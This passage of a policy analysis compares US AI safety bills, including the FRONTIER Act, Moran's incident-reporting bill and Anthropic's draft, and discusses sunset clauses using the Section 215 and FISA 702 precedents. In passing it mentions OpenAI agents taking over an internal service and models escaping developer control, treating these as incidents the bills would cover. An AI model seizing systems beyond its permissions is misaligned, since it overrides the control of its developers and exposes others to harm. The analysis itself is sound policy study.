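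The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the compromise draft the same day, saying in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the proposal "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft has not become law, and lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027.

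If the draft did become law, Congress would have four choices at the end of the three years.

| What Congress renews | Federal duties on developers | State duties on model development |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | Continue | Still blocked |
| Only the federal duties | Continue | Possible again |
| Only the ban on state laws | End | Still blocked |
| Neither | End | Possible again |

If Congress did nothing, the three state laws would probably become enforceable again, provided the states had kept them. Both developers and safety advocates would therefore have a reason to support renewal, since developers would otherwise face state laws again and advocates would lose the federal audits. The worst result for safety would be renewing only the ban, which would leave developers with neither set of duties. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the ban depend on the federal duties remaining in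 force.

Three years might also be too short to learn much. The federal government would have to license auditors before audits could begin. If licensing took a year and Congress needed eight months to pass a renewal, lawmakers would have to start work on the renewal after only two rounds of audits.

### Section 215: years of routine renewal, then a lapse

American surveillance law shows how repeated sunset dates work in practice. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and put an expiry date on many of its powers. One was Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and espionage investigations with an order from a secret court.

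Congress missed its first deadline, in 2005, and extended the expiring powers for about three months. In March 2006 it made most of them permanent but kept a sunset on Section 215 and two others. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* describes how Congress responded to the next deadline, at the end of 2009, with a two-month extension in a defense spending bill and then a one-year renewal without changes. Congress extended the powers again in 2011.

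During these years the government was using Section 215 to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, but the public did not know until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents in 2013. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. This is the clearest case of a sunset leading to real re-examination. The deadline forced a vote, but lawmakers had already voted on the same power several times without changing the programme. The difference in 2015 was that the public knew how the government used it. Lawmakers deciding whether to renew an AI rule would similarly need incident reports, audits and test results to judge whether it was working.

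Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020, although Congress had not judged the power unnecessary. Both chambers had passed versions of a renewal by the end of May, but they never agreed on a final text, and House leaders called off a vote after President Trump threatened a veto. The FBI could keep using the power for investigations that had begun before the lapse.

### Section 702: repeated extensions and the lapse of 2026

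Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with help from American companies and without a court order for each target. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The renewals sometimes involved serious debate. In 2024, a proposal to require a warrant before officials searched the data for Americans' communications failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

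The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days, and then by about six weeks. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the House had also passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up. According to CyberScoop, House leaders had agreed to attach an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency to get that renewal passed. CyberScoop also reports that the Senate's majority leader said the ban had no chance in the Senate.

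In June the House rejected another three-week extension by 218 votes to 198 (Washington Examiner, *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*), and Section 702 expired on 12 June. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. The privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*). Both may be partly right, but neither suggests that Congress weighed the programme and decided to end it.

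The lapse of FISA Section 702 did not stop the surveillance conducted under it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until their own expiry dates, and in March the court had reportedly approved the programme for another year. Agencies could therefore continue for about nine months after the law ended. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target. As of 22 June, the date of the analysis, Congress could still restore the law, with or without changes, or leave it repealed.

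Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any risk Congress could have avoided was irresponsible. The transition period made the missed deadline less dangerous, but it also reduced the pressure to agree.

### What studies of temporary laws have found

Scholars have found a similar mix of real debate and routine extension. Gersen's main case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government agreed for three years to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. A temporary law seemed sensible because nobody could estimate the risk well, and better data might become available before it lapsed.

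Gersen gives the approach a "somewhat mixed" review. Renewal was not automatic. Congress considered several bills and in 2005 chose a moderate one, which required larger losses before the government would pay and set another sunset. But many of the expected benefits did not appear. Insurers should have had a reason to be candid because they knew they would need Congress again, yet they told lawmakers that private companies could readily insure natural disasters, unlike terrorism. Private insurers had long struggled with natural disasters, and some had lobbied for similar federal help. Congress renewed the act again in 2007, 2015 and 2019.

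*Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a subsidy that Congress created as a local fix for a temporary problem, and that grew over repeated extensions until it was very hard to repeal. Kysar (2011) is more skeptical of sunsets in general and finds that they don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

In 1976, American states began passing sunset laws, which would close government agencies unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. About half the states adopted some version. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the early reviews probably removed some low-value agencies, but the process became routine once the remaining agencies learned to survive it. AI companies could learn to handle renewal in the same way, especially because they know more about their models than legislators do.

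These examples don't show that permanent laws would have done better. In 2001 Congress authorised military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, with no expiry date. Presidents relied on it for two decades, and Congress never had to vote on whether to keep it. A routine renewal at least gives opponents a debate and a recorded vote.

### The argument for sunsets in AI law

The main argument for sunsets starts from the claim that lawmakers are likely to make mistakes when they regulate a new technology. This seems clearly true of AI, where compute thresholds have quickly become outdated. Gersen adds that people often overreact to newly recognised risks, so a temporary law lets a legislature respond to public fear without committing itself for decades. People may also underreact, and an expiry date would create an opportunity to strengthen a weak AI law passed before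 a serious incident.

The case for sunset clauses also depends on lawmakers knowing more when the rule expires. Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules when regulators can't predict how an innovation will develop, because regulators can test such rules and review them systematically. *The Innovation State* (2015) also suggests sunsets for fast-changing technology, where a rule can easily become obsolete. Lawmakers learn from a temporary rule only if someone collects the evidence. Companies may also behave differently under a rule they expect to disappear, and Gersen warns that this can make the evidence misleading.

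Supporters of sunset clauses must also show that, without an expiry date, lawmakers would leave an outdated rule alone. The EU's unchanged threshold of 10^25 FLOP is evidence for this. Their weakest premise is that an approaching deadline makes lawmakers use what they have learned. The history of Sections 215 and 702 suggests that this happens only sometimes, and that lawmakers pass short extensions or strike unrelated bargains at least as often.

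A sunset clause also makes sense only if a lapse would do less harm than an outdated rule. That is plausible for a ban on state laws but much less so for a duty to protect model weights from theft. If Congress renewed that duty two months late, one successful attack during the gap would be enough to steal the weights, and the renewal could not recover them.

#### Investment

Companies may be unwilling to invest in complying with a rule that could soon end. Suppose a monitoring system costs $30 million to build and saves a developer $8 million a year in expected fines. If the rule lasts three years, the developer saves only $24 million and has no financial reason to build the system. If there is a chance q that Congress will renew the rule for another three years, the system is worth building when

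24 + 24q > 30, or q > 25%

Audit firms would face the same choice about hiring and training staff. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, replies that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this gives people more certainty in the long run. Companies know a sunset date in advance, which helps them plan, but the last-minute extensions of Section 702 show that they may still not know whether the rules will lapse on that date.

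#### Enforcement

Under American federal law, penalties for past violations survive the end of a temporary statute unless the statute provides otherwise, so a company generally can't escape punishment by breaking a rule shortly before it expires. Staffing is a harder problem, because a regulator may struggle to recruit specialists for a programme with one year left. Investigations can also take months, as California's investigation of OpenAI did. A transition clause like the one for Section 702 could at least let auditors finish their work and keep existing orders in force.

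#### Lobbying

Each renewal gives companies another chance to weaken a rule. If a safety duty expires by default, opponents can end it by blocking a single renewal. Gersen counters that repeated votes also let lawmakers punish lobbyists who misled them earlier, though the insurers' testimony suggests that this threat is not always enough. Politicians can also benefit from renewals, because interest groups have to keep seeking their support.

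Lawmakers can reduce these problems by applying the sunset only to the part of a rule most likely to go out of date. For example, a state could let its 10^26 FLOP threshold expire after three years and have an agency's figure replace it automatically, while keeping the duties to publish a framework and report incidents permanent. Lawmakers would still have a reason to revisit the threshold, but if they failed to agree, the duties would remain in force.

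## US federal bills that combine several triggers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill is based on part of their June draft but drops the three-year sunset. Like the draft that Anthropic was circulating in Congress that autumn, it uses several triggers in sequence. A compute threshold determines which developers the bill covers, tests and incidents trigger reporting, and a finding of imminent danger lets the government stop a model.

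The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a draft from June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, overrides less. It blocks only state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but it does so permanently, whereas the June draft's ban would have lasted three years.

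### The FRONTIER Act's sequence of triggers

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its other duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Trigger | What begins |
|---|---|
| Training a model above 10^26 FLOP | A public report with each release, and a duty to report incidents |
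| Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A safety framework, a yearly audit, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and registration |
| Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Assessments by a government-licensed verifier at least every six months |
| The verifier finds that a new ability has made an earlier assessment wrong | An extra report within seven days |
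| The developer reasonably believes a critical safety incident has happened | A report within 72 hours |
| A frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict it |

The FRONTIER Act's size tests apply on the first day of each month, so they can cover a growing company sooner than California's test, which uses the previous calendar year. The hypothetical company that earned $400 million in 2026 became a large frontier developer in California only in January 2028, but it would have reached the Act's middle tier by March 2026 if it had also spent enough on AI. A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion of its investors' money before it sells anything stays in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or verifier.

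The Commerce Department must review all these thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but it can only raise them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally capable models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover them.

#### Reports come early

The bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's SB 53, but it does not require death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control. The Hugging Face hack would therefore probably have counted if either of OpenAI's models was above 10^26 FLOP. The bill does not define "loss of control". If the term covers the agents' takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, the report would have been due three days before the break-in began. Commerce could then have ordered an extra assessment straight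 away.

#### The power to stop a model

Commerce could not have stopped OpenAI's tests as easily, because it can use that power only if a catastrophic risk is imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's and uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Once the Secretary makes a preliminary finding of such a risk, the bill lets the Secretary issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, before any hearing. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the Secretary can skip that step in an emergency. The order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90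 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

Courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so a mistaken or politically motivated order could keep a model off the market for weeks. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day. The power covers frontier models from developers of any size, but not models below the compute threshold, however dangerous they are.

### The June bill on dangerous capabilities

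A separate bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) (H.R. 9477), would reach some of those models. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June. The bill has no compute threshold, but it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models that could pose significant risks.

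The developer of a designated model would have seven days to report incidents and certain abilities, including those that could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a weapon. The same deadline would apply to evidence that the model can speed up AI research without being prompted. The developer would also have to report near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious.

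The bill also protects companies that report, much as the aviation system protects pilots. Governments could not use the reported information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, though they could punish the underlying conduct if they found the evidence independently. Commerce could still use a report to prevent a danger to the public, but the bill doesn't expressly let it stop a model, so it would have to find that power in another law. The two House bills would work well together, since officials could learn of a dangerous ability before an incident under Moran's bill and might be able to act on it under the FRONTIER Act, though their power under that act would still be limited by its 10^26 FLOP threshold.

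### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft set out proposals the company had been promoting since June. The draft's compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. It is unclear whether the draft also has a company-size test.

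Independent evaluators would check covered developers and their models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, they would not need a licence.

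To block a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. No other agency could suspend a model.

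The two proposals specify almost the same amounts of harm. They differ mainly in who decides and in timing, since the FRONTIER Act puts the hearing after the order and Anthropic's draft puts it before. Anthropic had its own reasons to want a judge involved. When it published the June proposals behind the draft, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

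### Too broad at the start, too late at the end

David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected to the compute threshold. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

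The numbers support a milder version of this claim. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can already pay, and the price is falling. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 has about twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26. "Most of Silicon Valley" seems exaggerated, since most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train at this scale.

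Safety advocates objected to the draft's rules for blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

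Waiting until the danger is imminent is a particular problem for cyberattacks. A model can have a dangerous skill for months before anyone plans to use it, and by the time officials can prove that an attack is close, it may be too late to prevent it. If the developer has published the weights, a court order can't recall them. This criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, but less strongly, because the Secretary can act on just a preliminary finding.

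Sacks and the safety advocates were talking about different triggers, so both can be right. Anthropic's draft could cover many harmless start-ups and still fail to stop the rare dangerous model in time. Lawmakers could answer both objections by exempting small developers from routine evaluations while making it easier to block any model that proves dangerous. Raising the compute threshold would satisfy Sacks, but if the power to block depended on the same threshold, the government could block fewer models.

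Bullock expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would reduce the burden on start-ups but give Commerce worse evidence to take to court. The draft gives Commerce no power to fix this later by setting standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least be able to evolve.

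Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on some points, including company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his reply. Cimino's firmest promise was that Anthropic would rewrite the draft bill's section on state laws to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

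Cimino defended involving a court in blocking decisions as a guard against abuse, and compared it to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. But he agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and offered to discuss it further without promising a change. He said the 50-person and $1 billion figures came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He also said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether the ideas in Amodei's first essay on pacing AI could become policy.

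Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He cited Anthropic's own Fable 5 as evidence that the government can already do this informally, and thought a formal process with a quick court challenge would be much better. The FRONTIER Act is close to that, except that the court challenge could come weeks later.

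### One model under both proposals

Suppose a start-up with no other models trains one with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Tests then show that the model can break into well-defended networks without help.

| Step | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes 10^25 FLOP | No duty | Duties begin, including outside evaluation |
| Training ends at 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No duty, because the model is at half the threshold | No new duty |
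| Tests reveal the cyber ability | No duty | The evaluator must report it within 72 hours, but only if the risk is imminent |
| The start-up releases the model | No duty to publish a report | Commerce can't block the release without a court order |
| Officials learn that criminals are about to use it against a power grid, with likely damage above $1 billion | No power to suspend the model | Commerce may ask a court to block it |
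| The court agrees | Not applicable | The start-up must obey the order |

The FRONTIER Act would not apply to this model unless the start-up added more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP of further training. Anthropic's draft applies from early in training, but discovering the dangerous ability might not trigger anything by itself. Moran's bill is the only one of the three under which the discovery alone could trigger a duty. If Commerce had already designated the model, the start-up would have to report the ability within seven days of the tests, whether or not anyone planned an attack.

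The result is different if one of the largest developers trains the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under both proposals, the outside evaluator has 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model the day Commerce is told. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to prepare its own case and win in court. If that took two weeks, the order would come 17 days after the evaluator's finding instead of three, too late to prevent an attack on day 10.

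Each step in a sequence of triggers can lose a dangerous model. Suppose a compute threshold covers 70% of dangerous models, evaluators recognise the danger in 80% of those, and the government stops half of the models reported to it in time. Together they stop

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 28%

of dangerous models. Faster orders that raised the last figure to 90% would bring the total to about 50%. However good the later steps became, the total could never exceed 70% unless another trigger, such as the capability thresholds in Moran's bill, caught some of the models below the compute threshold.

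### Status after the midterm elections

None of the three proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that Moran's bill also went to Energy and Commerce. Neither committee appears to have acted on either bill since. Anthropic's text is still a discussion draft with no bill number, and the company does not seem to have published the revision it promised.

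Both House bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them in the few weeks left. Semafor wrote in September that only a Senate bill then in preparation had a chance of passing before 2027. Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were drafting that bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees from January. Trahan is a Democrat, so a new version of the FRONTIER Act could find support in those committees, but the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the June draft that the act came from. Sponsors of a new version will have to reconsider how much state law to override, and could also let Commerce lower the compute threshold.
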